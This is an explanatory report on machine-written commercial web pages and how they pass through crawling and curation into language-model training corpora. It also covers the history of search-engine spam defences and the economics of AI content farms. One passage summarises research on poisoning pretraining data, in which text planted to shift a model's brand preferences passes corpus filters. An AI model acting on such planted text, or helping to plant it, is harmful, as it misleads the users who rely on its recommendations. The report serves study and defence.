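# Machine-Written Commercial Web Pages and the Training Data of Future Language Models

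## How a web page becomes training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn language and facts mostly from text that people put online for other purposes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of training text. It also estimates that by August 2026 about a quarter of the pages a crawler can reach contained text that a language model had written or edited.

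Some machine-written web pages exist to make money. A publisher can have a model write a thousand product guides in an afternoon, and each costs so little that a few visits, one sale or a mention in a chatbot's answer may cover it. When a developer next gathers text for a new model, the guides are on the web with everything else. The mostly automatic steps between a published page and a finished model strongly affect whether this text gets into later models, how it affects them, and whether developers can keep it out.

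### Pretraining

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that might come next. The training program checks which token came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. The procedure does not check whether the text is true, so the model trains on a false sentence or a sales pitch in the same way as on a textbook. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretraining takes more than 90% of the computing.

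Developers decide how much text to use with the help of scaling laws, formulas that estimate which combination of model size and text quantity makes the best use of a given computing budget. The best known, Chinchilla, suggests about 20 tokens for each parameter, or 640 billion tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters. Developers now go far beyond that, partly because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one trained briefly. The Allen Institute trained its 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 trillion for Meta's Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

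A pretraining corpus is the final collection of text that a model trains on. Carefully edited sources cannot fill one of that size. The Allen Institute got 3.7 billion tokens from English Wikipedia and Wikibooks, less than a thousandth of what it needed.

### From page to corpus

A crawl is an automated collection of web pages at a given time. The largest public series comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has gathered pages since 2008. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists GPT-3, BLOOM and Falcon among the models that used filtered versions of its archive. By Common Crawl's count, its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the slightly smaller August crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). About a third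 of those pages, 0.7 billion, had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

Curation is all the steps that turn a raw crawl into a corpus. An imaginary guide to the best dehumidifiers for a small basement can illustrate them. A model wrote the guide in a few seconds for a publisher that has never owned a dehumidifier. The publisher earns money from advertisements around the text and from commissions when readers click through to a shop.

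The crawler has to find the page first. It follows links from pages it already knows, but it can fetch only a limited number, so it has to prioritize. Ostendorff (2026) explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that Common Crawl does this using harmonic centrality, a measure of how few link-steps separate a site from the rest of the web. A new site with hardly any links pointing to it may wait a long time to be crawled. Site owners can also block crawlers, though a publisher who wants chatbots to cite a page has little reason to. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of machine-written websites, He and Govindan (2026) point out that Common Crawl does not open pages in a browser, so it misses much of the text that scripts load.

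Most of what the crawler stores is not prose. In the August 2026 crawl, the compressed raw files take up more than fourteen times the space of the plain-text files. An extraction program therefore strips out the code, menus, cookie notices and footers and keeps the main text. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but corpus builders often prefer to extract their own. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, avoided the supplied version because it contains leftover menus and boilerplate. Extraction also removes most advertisements. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that the content of automatically placed ads does not appear in the extracted text. The dehumidifier guide therefore enters the corpus without the ads that paid for it, but with the text written to attract readers.

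A language filter comes next, usually a small, fast classifier that estimates which language a text is in. The Allen Institute keeps only English, with a cut-off of 0.65 estimated probability, according to Graf and colleagues. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi model called LilMoo, uses a cut-off of 0.69 for Hindi.

Hand-written rules also filter pages. The Allen Institute's set removes addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that are very short or very long, documents with too many symbols or too few letters, and text that is highly repetitive or contains common spam phrases. C4, an early public corpus, excluded any page with fewer than three sentences and any line without closing punctuation. Rules like these are good at catching keyword lists and broken pages, but a guide in tidy paragraphs can pass all of them, and none concerns who wrote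 the text or whether it is correct.

Duplicates are a large problem in any crawl, because the crawler returns to the same sites and because sites copy one another. *Olmo 3* describes three passes:

- The first computes a fingerprint of each document and deletes all but one of any exact match.
- The second uses MinHash, a method that breaks documents into short overlapping sequences and compares compact samples of them, to find pages that differ only in, say, a header. From each group it keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, which need not be the original publisher's.
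- The third looks inside documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, and cuts the repeats.

If a model wrote the dehumidifier guide by rewording someone else's, the two guides will share few long sequences of words, so all three passes will probably treat the reworded one as new text.

A small model called a quality classifier now scores the page. The word "quality" is misleading here. Ostendorff uses it to mean a document's predicted usefulness for pretraining, not its intrinsic merit, and this prediction is itself only a proxy for the finished model's benchmark results. Builders show the classifier examples of good and bad text, and it gives high scores to pages that resemble the good ones, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. One of the classifiers behind GneissWeb, a corpus from IBM, had 200,000 good examples, and a language model wrote 190,000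 of them.

In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. The Allen Institute sorted its web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 levels of quality, which makes 480 bins. To set the proportions of topics and other sources, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. Some text is included several times, so a collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the final mix. The developer may therefore repeat pages from favoured bins and leave out pages from poor ones.

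The LilMoo team follows this order closely, but the Allen Institute checks a page's language only after applying most of its rules, and the *MoganBert-TR* team scores quality before removing duplicates.

### Two current corpora

The Allen Institute's corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Ordinary web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Mathematical pages, another 2.6%, also come from Common Crawl, bringing the crawl's total share to about 79%. The corpus uses crawls up to the end of December 2024, so it includes only about two years of pages from after ChatGPT's release.

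NVIDIA's recent corpus is larger, and a smaller share of it comes from the web. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports pretraining on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. Web crawls supplied about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or about 46% overall. The rest includes code, mathematics, legal and academic texts, and text in 11 languages other than English.

Other public examples are near the top of that range or above it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it web data. FineWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts its size at more than 18.5 trillion tokens.

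These corpora have to stand in for many that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases with downloadable weights. Developers adequately disclosed how much data they used for 37 of the releases, but they adequately disclosed the kinds of sources for only three. Naming Common Crawl as a source does not help much either, because the training data depends on which pages the developer kept. Any estimate of how far the open projects' practices carry over to the leading commercial models is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one.

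### Which pages are at issue

In this report, a machine-written commercial page meets three conditions. A language model produced or substantially rewrote its main text. Someone published it to make money from advertising, sales, commissions or paid mentions. And the publisher shaped it to rank in search results (search engine optimisation, or SEO) or to appear in chatbots' answers (generative engine optimisation, or GEO).

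Any of these can be true without the others. People wrote commission-driven product guides by hand long before 2022, and many hobbyists now publish model output without making money from it. The spam policy in Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) targets the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". By contrast, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, uses the label "AI content farm", which also covers propaganda. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, the label applies only if a significant share of a site's content is AI-generated, the site does not disclose this, and its layout misleads readers about where the articles came from.

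A page can meet the three conditions whether or not it is accurate. Every line of the dehumidifier guide might be correct, and a careless human reviewer might get the same facts wrong.

Still, machine-written sites do tend to be commercial. He and Govindan studied sites whose informational prose is nearly all model output. Compared with other sites, these more often sell goods or services and less often belong to a private person or an organisation. They also make less effort to win subscribers and seem to rely on one-off visits. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a crude case in which a single group ran more than 200 sites to carry advertising. The operators had left their writing prompts in the sites' code, where researchers at DoubleVerify found them.

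Machine-written commercial pages are easy to confuse with the synthetic text that developers make on purpose for training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a language model rephrase web pages of medium-high quality from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. The developer of such text knows which model wrote it, from what source and with what instructions, and can test whether it helps. Nobody knows all this about a stray page in a crawl. The two kinds of text can overlap, though, because the snapshots ran to the middle of 2025. If they included a machine-written product guide that scored well enough on quality, NVIDIA's model will have rewritten it too, producing deliberate synthetic text based on a commercial page.

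Some businesses write their own web pages and use AI to polish them. A roofer who describes the firm's work and has a chatbot fix the grammar has still supplied the information. Researchers He and Govindan separate such polished text from sites that a model wrote with little human input. Visokay and colleagues count generated and revised text together, so their estimate of about a quarter covers far more than the pages at issue here. There is no sharp line between correcting a text and substantially rewriting it, so any count of machine-written pages depends on where the researchers drew theirs.

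The last related topic is data poisoning, which means planting text so that a model trained on it behaves as the planter wants. Graf and colleagues consider attackers who want a future model to repeat certain claims or recommendations, and attackers who want to make the model worse. Planted text has to pass through the same crawling and curation as the dehumidifier guide, so research on one is informative about the other. Unlike these attackers, the usual publisher wants immediate clicks and gives no thought to what a model might later learn from the page.

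GEO weakens that distinction. Common Crawl now offers SEO and GEO practitioners a free guide on how to "stay visible in the crawl that trains" AI systems. For most businesses, this only means making sure the crawler can reach an honest website. But a manufacturer that floods the web with praise of its own dehumidifiers, hoping future chatbots will recommend them, has much the same aim as the first kind of attacker Graf and colleagues describe. Their experiments used rival brands, including Citroën and Renault, to test whether planted text could shift a model's preference. On a strict reading of the definition, that manufacturer is poisoning data, even though its motive is commercial.

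## How web spam and search engines shaped each other

Publishers were mass-producing pages for search engines by the mid-1990s, long before language models existed. Search engines face much the same problem as corpus builders. Both have to judge billions of pages automatically, using properties that the publishers control. Web spam is the usual name for pages built to rank higher than they deserve. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) describes how spammers targeted each new ranking signal in turn, first the words on a page, then links, then clicks.

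Most spammers wanted money. Castillo and Davison quote estimates that in 2005 a spammer earned a few dollars for each sale referred to Amazon or eBay, about $6 for a sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to stay profitable and had to attract them with pages that cost little to make.

### Words and links

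Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words. A standard formula, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times each query word appears on a page by a measure of the word's rarity across the whole collection, then adds up the results. Spirin and Han point out in *Survey on Web Spam Detection* that a spammer can easily repeat a word, which is called keyword stuffing, but cannot change how rare it is on the web. Spammers packed search terms into page titles and web addresses, and hid text by making it the same colour as the background. They also abused meta tags, descriptions in a page's code that browsers do not display, until search engines gave the tags little weight or none.

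Links looked harder to fake, because other people make them. PageRank, which Google's founders developed at Stanford in the late 1990s, scores a page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself scores well. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the formula like this:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

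r(p) is the score of page p. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, so a page that links to many others passes little of its score to each. N is the number of pages in the web, and α is a constant, usually 0.85.

In a web of five pages, a library page and a magazine page link to each other, and a spammer owns a shop page and two filler pages. The shop links to both fillers, and each filler links back to the shop. Every page starts with a score of 0.2. In each round, a page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives a fixed 0.03, which is 0.15 divided by five. After one round the shop has 0.85 × (0.2 + 0.2) + 0.03 = 0.37, and each filler has 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.115. The library and the magazine stay at 0.2. The scores of the spammer's pages swing up and down before settling at 0.29 for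 the shop and 0.15 for each filler, so the two filler pages have lifted the shop above the library and the magazine.

This is a link farm, and the trick also worked on the real web. Castillo and Davison cite a test on 100 million pages in which 11 of the 20 pages with the highest PageRank had got there through manipulated links.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and his co-authors, at Stanford and Yahoo, proposed a repair that relies on a simple observation: good pages seldom link to bad ones. Their method, TrustRank, has four steps:

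- Choose pages for a person to inspect, preferring those from which links lead to many other pages. Running PageRank with every link reversed finds them.
- Have an expert decide which of these pages are good. They become the seeds.
- Give the fixed part of the score to the seeds alone, instead of sharing it among all pages.
- Run the PageRank calculation as before, usually for about 20 rounds.

If the library is the only seed in the five-page web, it is the only page that receives a fixed 0.15 in each round. Trust flows between the library and the magazine, and none reaches the spammer. If the spammer then posts a comment on the magazine's page with a link to the shop, the scores change to those in the last column of the table.

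| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library (seed) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Magazine | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Shop | 0.29 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Each filler page | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |

One careless link from a trusted page is enough to rank the shop first again, because the shop and its fillers link only to each other, so any trust that reaches them stays among them. The small size of this example web exaggerates the effect. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' seven-page example, a bad page with a link from a good one scores 0.13, just above a good page at 0.12. Another good page scores zero because no page links to it.

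They also tried the method on the index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, grouping several billion pages into 31 million sites. The list of sites whose links led furthest was full of spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories to look well connected. After discarding sites that no major directory listed, the researchers inspected 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to have a clearly identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university, government body or company.

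To measure the result, they sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 groups with equal total scores, drew 50 sites from each group and labelled them by hand. Nearly 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When they sorted by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained almost no spam. The same researcher labelled the seeds and the test sites, so the test was not fully independent, but the difference is large.

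TrustRank put new sites at a disadvantage because sites with no incoming links received no trust unless someone picked them as seeds. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links. The seeds may also cover some subjects much better than others. *Topical TrustRank*, a later variant that calculates trust separately for each subject, cut spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with the original.

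### Looking for signs of mass production

Other researchers looked for traces left by spammers' software. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, a Microsoft paper by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), proposed searching for statistical outliers. If you plot some property across the whole web, most pages fall along a smooth curve, and a large bump often means that one program produced many pages. Their patent application, *Content evaluation* (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), gives the example of pages with exactly 1,001 incoming links. The curve predicts about 2,000 such pages, but the data contain 369,457.

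Many of their clues concern a whole site or machine. Thousands of site names may lead to a single computer, all the pages on a site may have nearly the same number of words, or a site's text may change almost completely between visits. Spirin and Han report a success rate of 97.2% in detecting the most volatile spam sites from their rate of change alone. The figure covers only those sites, and much spam hardly changes. According to the patent application, some honest services, such as those hosting personal pages, also put thousands of names on one address.

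Spam was already common. Researchers checked two samples of pages by hand and found that 61 of 751 (8.1%) and 37 of 535 (6.9%) were spam, according to *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog post summarising the Microsoft paper.

A page's text also helped to identify spam. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, inspected 17,168 English pages from a crawl for Microsoft's search engine and labelled 13.8% of them as spam. Spam pages tended to have longer titles. Repetition was another sign of spam. Of the pages repetitive enough for a standard compression program to shrink them to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Pages made up of very common or very rare three-word sequences were also suspicious. Rare sequences suggest that a program had picked the words at random.

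Even the best single property, compressibility, found only 27.9% of the spam. Ntoulas and colleagues then combined their measurements in a set of decision trees, which sort pages through a series of threshold tests. This classifier found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.3%. Because legitimate pages far outnumbered spam, those 199 still made up about one in eleven of the pages it flagged.

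The rules that corpus builders use against repetitive text resemble these tests. He and Govindan note that the Allen Institute's Dolma filter also rejects pages with too few common English words. Language model output usually passes because it is less repetitive than a keyword list and uses common words about as often as people do. Ntoulas and colleagues had warned that spammers could fool some of their measures and that the classifier might get worse over time.

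### Copies, content farms and paid links

Spammers who wanted readable text could copy it. To catch them, the Microsoft team grouped near-identical pages, using a method much like the MinHash pass that corpus builders run today. The largest groups were spam, according to Spirin and Han. Spammers then mixed sentences from many sources, or "spun" articles by having software swap words for synonyms until the copy shared few long passages with the original. Spun text often read badly, which made it easier to spot. A language model can reword an article in clean prose, as in the dehumidifier guide.

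Content farms published large volumes of cheap text to attract search visits and advertising money. The best-known company, Demand Media, used search data to pick topics that people were looking up and advertisers would pay for, then commissioned short articles from freelancers for around $15 each. These articles were original, grammatical and relevant to the query, so duplicate checks and relevance scores gave search engines little reason to reject them.

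Google responded in February 2011 with an update called Panda. Google had asked outside testers questions such as whether they would give a site their credit card details, and looked for measurable properties that separated the sites they trusted from the rest. Google reported that the update noticeably changed 11.8% of searches in the United States. It also warned that weak pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site, so a content farm's weak articles could now hurt the ranking of its other articles.

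Google's next big target was paid links. A spammer who buys a link on a real, well-regarded site gets some of that site's PageRank without building a link farm. In April 2012 Google released Penguin, which demoted sites with suspicious patterns of incoming links and affected about 3% of English searches. This also made it possible to hurt a competitor by buying bad links to its site. Since 2016 Penguin has mostly ignored such links instead of demoting the sites they point to. Google's current rules allow publishers to sell links as advertising if they mark the links in the page's code so that they pass on no ranking credit.

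Product reviews are a good test of search engines' efforts against spam, because publishers can earn commissions on sales through affiliate links. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results for 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. On average, higher-ranked pages were more heavily optimised for search, carried more affiliate links and showed more signs of poor writing. Google's updates reduced affiliate spam, but the effect was mostly short-lived.

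The study measured the text and the links, not whether anyone had tested the products, so it doesn't show how many of the recommendations were bad. An affiliate link doesn't prove that a page is spam either, because many careful reviewers also rely on commissions. Still, the study is fairly strong evidence that more than a decade after Panda, search engines had limited commercial spam but not solved the problem.

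### Borrowed reputations and mass generation

Once search engines judged whole sites, spammers had a reason to put their pages on sites that already had a good reputation. One way is to buy a domain name after its owner lets it lapse, and hope that the old links and reputation still count. Google gives the example of casino pages on the former site of an elementary school. Another way is to pay an established site to carry the pages. A business newspaper might rent out a section to a coupon company, whose pages then rank higher than they would on the company's own site.

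In March 2024 Google introduced policies against both practices and against mass-producing pages, which it calls "scaled content abuse". The rule on mass-produced pages broadened an earlier one on automatically generated content, because it was no longer always clear whether low-quality pages came purely from automation. In effect, Google now judges a page by its purpose and value rather than by who or what wrote it. This means it doesn't need a reliable detector of machine-written text, but purpose and value are not easy to measure either.

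Google's rule against pages that borrow an established site's reputation also depends on more than their text. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that moving the offending pages to another established site may recreate the problem there. Moving the same pages to a new domain with no reputation is much less likely to cause a problem.

Under its current policies, Google may penalise the borrowed section by hand for searchers outside the European Economic Area. For searchers inside it, Google may instead rank the section separately from the rest of the site, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages on their own merits. The policies now also count attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search as spam.

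Google updates its spam systems between policy changes and reveals little about what has changed. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) found nothing specifically new in the August 2025 update, which took almost four weeks to roll out. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) counted the June update as the second of 2026. Another followed in August and took less than three days, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026). The secrecy frustrates honest site owners, who may lose traffic without knowing why, but it also hinders spammers, who have to guess which signals matter.

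### What worked

The defences against web spam that lasted longest relied on signals that were hard to fake. Meta tags soon became useless as a signal because anyone can fill them in. Links were harder to get, especially from a site that a careful person had vetted. But a signal that is hard to fake stays useful only until someone sells it cheaply, as happened with links and later with the reputations of whole sites. It also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since they have not had time to earn it. Builders of training corpora face the same trade-off if they use trust scores to choose text.

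Judging whole sites and their owners, rather than single pages, also helped. A program can keep varying one page, but a pattern across thousands of pages is harder to hide. He and Govindan found the same with language-model output. They missed 15.2% of mostly machine-written sites when they classified each site from one page, and 1.5% when they used 15 pages. False alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.12%. Many of the mostly machine-written sites they found on the web also share an owner, so identifying one could lead to others. This approach works less well on mixed sites, where judging the whole site at once either penalizes good pages or protects bad ones.

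Other researchers studied how spam made money. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2007), in *Spam Double-Funnel*, identified spam pages by the sites to which they redirected visitors, and traced the connections between spammers and advertisers. Spammers need longer to find a new source of income than to replace a page, which takes seconds. An advertiser that learns where its ads appear can stop paying for them.

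How good a spam filter has to be also depends on how much a page earns and what it costs to write. Ntoulas and colleagues argued that detection need not be perfect as long as it makes spam unprofitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a page earns $20 if it escapes detection and nothing otherwise. If a freelancer charges $15 to write it, catching a quarter of such pages is enough to wipe out the profit. If a language model writes it for five cents, the search engine has to catch 99.75% of them. A filter that catches 86% would make the freelancer's pages unprofitable but not the language model's. Removing the whole site after finding a few bad pages cuts the publisher's profit much further, because the pages that escaped detection stop earning too.

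### Where training differs from search

A search engine can demote a spam site within days of discovering it, and can reverse the decision if it demotes an honest site by accident. Mistakes in training data are much harder to correct. Each page slightly changes parameters that every other page also changes, so a developer who later identifies a bad batch cannot simply remove its effect from the model. The dependable remedy is to remove the pages from the corpus and train again, which is very expensive. A page that Google has demoted also remains on the web, where a crawler can collect it.

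Search engines also use their users' clicks to adjust rankings, as Spirin and Han describe, although spammers fake those too, sometimes with networks of hijacked computers. Pretraining provides no comparable feedback on individual pages. Developers can see how a model performs after training on trillions of tokens, but they can learn almost nothing from that about a single page, such as a dehumidifier guide.

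Publishers don't get feedback from training corpora either, which probably helps the developer. Someone who wants to rank on Google can change a page, watch its position and try again, but a publisher gets no visitor, payment or notice when a page enters a training corpus. Far fewer people are therefore likely to be tuning pages against quality classifiers than against Google, so a good filter for training data may stay useful for longer than a good spam filter. The advantage is only partial, because fluent, well-organised prose may help a page with both search engines and quality classifiers, and publishers who practise GEO can test their pages on chatbots that search the web.

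Spam also differs from poor training text. Castillo and Davison stress that the opposite of spam is not high quality. In 2006 Google temporarily removed BMW's German site for breaking its rules, but the site's descriptions of cars may have been good training text. Conversely, Google permits plenty of dull advertising copy that a developer might want to leave out.

A search engine mostly needs its top results to be free of spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues could accept that TrustRank could not separate good from bad among the 13 million sites without incoming links, because those sites ranked low anyway and few people would see them. In a training corpus, however, a page that nobody would find through a search can supply as many tokens as a famous one. Corpus builders therefore have to judge the obscure pages that search engines could neglect, and they have the least evidence about those pages.

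## What machine-written pages earn and what ranking rewards

Many obscure pages exist because someone expects them to make money, and a page that costs almost nothing to write can make a profit with almost no readers. If a site earns $5 from advertising per thousand visits, a $20 freelance article breaks even at 4,000 visits, and an article that a language model wrote for two cents breaks even at four.

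Those figures are only illustrative, but a cost has been published for one real operation. DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, calls the group behind the 200-odd slop sites AutoBait. It found that the group spent less than $2.25 on each article page, according to Axios. At $5 per thousand visits, a page would earn that back within 450 visits.

The real number may have been much lower, because the pages carried an unusual amount of advertising. BestMediaInfo's *Inside the AI factory stealing millions from real journalism* reports that the articles were slideshows of up to 56 slides, each with up to eight ad banners. A reader who clicked through the longest slideshow could pass 448 ad positions. If each position earned a twentieth of a cent (an invented price), ten such readers would cover the cost. Most readers surely gave up long before the last slide, and not every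 position finds an advertiser. But PPC Land's *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop network costing advertisers millions* points out that every further ad is profit once a page has covered its cost, and that such a network can produce tens of thousands of pages a month.

Low costs also change which topics are worth covering. A publisher who pays $20 per article loses money on any subject that attracts fewer than 4,000 visits, which rules out most of the questions people type into a search engine. At two cents per article, nearly all of those questions are worth a page. Ten thousand pages with ten visits each would earn $500 and cost $200. Freelancers would have charged $200,000 for the same pages. The publisher also doesn't need to know which topics will attract visits. A hundred pages cost $2, so if 99 of them fail and one gets a thousand visits, the batch still makes a profit.

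French audience figures fit this pattern. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, measured visits to news sites that a language model had written wholly or in part. Of the 186 sites their panel visited, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month. The largest publisher reached 7.3 million people a month, though no single site reached more than 4.4 million. Visitors spent 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 on news sites generally. The researchers chose only sites that Google's Discover news feed had recommended, so the thousands of others on their list probably had far fewer readers.

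### Ways of earning

In display advertising, the publisher adds an advertising network's code to a page and the network fills the ad spaces automatically, usually by auction. Advertisers often don't know where their ads appear, so well-known brands end up funding content farms. The publisher needs visits but not satisfied readers, and some publishers buy the visits. Search Engine Land's *The implosion of the blogging-for-dollars revenue model* describes how they bought cheap traffic and sent it to pages covered in ads that paid more than the traffic cost. It also describes the wider business of making money from page views as in decline. A drop in revenue per visit hurts a publisher whose articles cost $20 each to produce much more than one whose pages cost two cents.

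Free visits are better still, and Google's Discover feed can deliver many at once. In *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, Waugh (2025) interviewed Jean-Marc Manach, the French journalist who has tracked these sites since early 2024. Manach said dozens of publishers try to get into Discover, hoping to earn thousands of dollars a day. Google replied that it keeps the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover.

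Affiliate links suit narrow topics, because someone comparing dehumidifiers for a small basement may be about to buy one. If the publisher earns a 4% commission on a $200 dehumidifier, one sale brings in $8. That is as much as 1,600 visits earn at the advertising rate above, and it covers the cost of 400 pages at two cents each.

A publisher can also earn money from a page that no one reads by selling links. In one example from He and Govindan, thirty-two mostly machine-written sites looked identical and ran the same code. They carried no ads or affiliate links, but all of them linked to sites in a Russian network called SAPE, where site owners pay for links to improve their rankings.

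Businesses use pages to find their own customers. A plumbing firm might publish hundreds of articles about leaks and boilers, each with a form for booking an appointment. If one job brings in $200, it covers the cost of 10,000 pages at two cents each.

Paid mentions in chatbot answers are the newest of these businesses. A company pays an agency to publish articles that AI search will find and repeat, so that a chatbot recommends the company's product. These pages don't need human readers either, because they are written for a program. This matters for training data because low traffic may discourage a publisher who relies on advertising, but it gives a seller of links or mentions no reason to stop.

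### Who publishes

He and Govindan counted a site as having a clear financial incentive if it carried ads or affiliate links, or if a language model that read some of its pages put it in a commercial category. In their sample from Common Crawl, 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites met this test, against 59.9% of other sites. Among the sites they found through Bing, the two groups had similar shares. This may be because owners of commercial sites of every kind work hard to get them into search results.

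He and Govindan examined about 10,000 mostly machine-written sites across both samples. Service businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics were the largest category, at 36%, followed by editorial sites at 29%, online shops at 14%, and sites built around affiliate links or SEO at 10%. Private individuals and organisations ran only 2% of the machine-written sites, compared with 20% of the other sites.

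The advertising on these sites fits their apparent reliance on one-off visits. Google's AdSense, which accepts small publishers, appeared on 16.9% of mostly machine-written sites and 12.1% of the rest. Networks that choose their publishers more carefully, or that use more elaborate auctions to raise prices, appeared on 3.7% of mostly machine-written sites and 6.3% of the rest. Links for subscriptions or donations appeared on 3.1% of mostly machine-written sites and 8.6% of the rest, a difference that held in every category of site.

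Some owners run many sites. An AdSense ID identifies the person or company that receives the money, and He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were about twice as likely as others to share an ID with another site (17.3% against 8.8%). The largest group had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with a generated portrait. The posts would have cost $5.8 million at $20 each, but only $5,800 at two cents each, which the revenue from four visits per post would cover.

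In the Common Crawl sample, 13.8% of the mostly machine-written editorial sites had no detectable income. Some looked like hobby sites, and others may have been new projects whose owners planned to add advertising later. The researchers could also have missed ads that load only after a visitor accepts cookies.

Some publishers take over domains that already have a history and traffic. Axios reports that the AutoBait group did this, including with a domain tied to a financial blogger who had died. Others buy whole publications and fill them with model output. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites...* that one such buyer, Brown Brothers Media, stopped publishing after their magazine, Futurism, investigated it.

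Several organisations have tried to count such sites, with very different results:

- NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages by March 2026, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. Its definition also requires strong evidence that nobody is properly checking the articles. The Decoder reported at the time that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.
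- Manach's list had passed 15,000 in French alone by July, according to Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of them.
- DoubleVerify counts low-quality machine-written sites that carry ads. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that the number rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. Monthly ad requests from such pages went from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

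The counts differ mainly because the sources define and search for these sites differently. All three report growth, but some of it may come from better searching, and both NewsGuard and DoubleVerify sell services that help advertisers avoid these sites. An ad request also shows only that a page requested an ad, not that the site earned money. If each of September's requests had earned a tenth of a cent, the total would have been $834,000, a modest sum for so many sites, though DoubleVerify presumably sees only part of the market. Its figures also imply that the average site had less traffic than a year earlier, which is expected when new sites cost so little.

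*Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, 2026) reports that AI-generated news sites reached 23 million people in France in April 2026, nearly 40% of the population, up from 15.7 million six months earlier. Part of the rise may reflect a broader selection of sites, because the later figure covers those recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal as well as by Google Discover. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google.

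### What search engines reward

To see how often people come across these sites when they search, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site, and for 63.5%, at least one of the first twenty did. These figures are minimums because the detector misses text from the newest language models.

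Bing did not seem to rank mostly machine-written sites much higher or lower than other sites. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for the others. This comparison covers only sites in the first twenty results, so it cannot show how many sites of either kind Bing left out.

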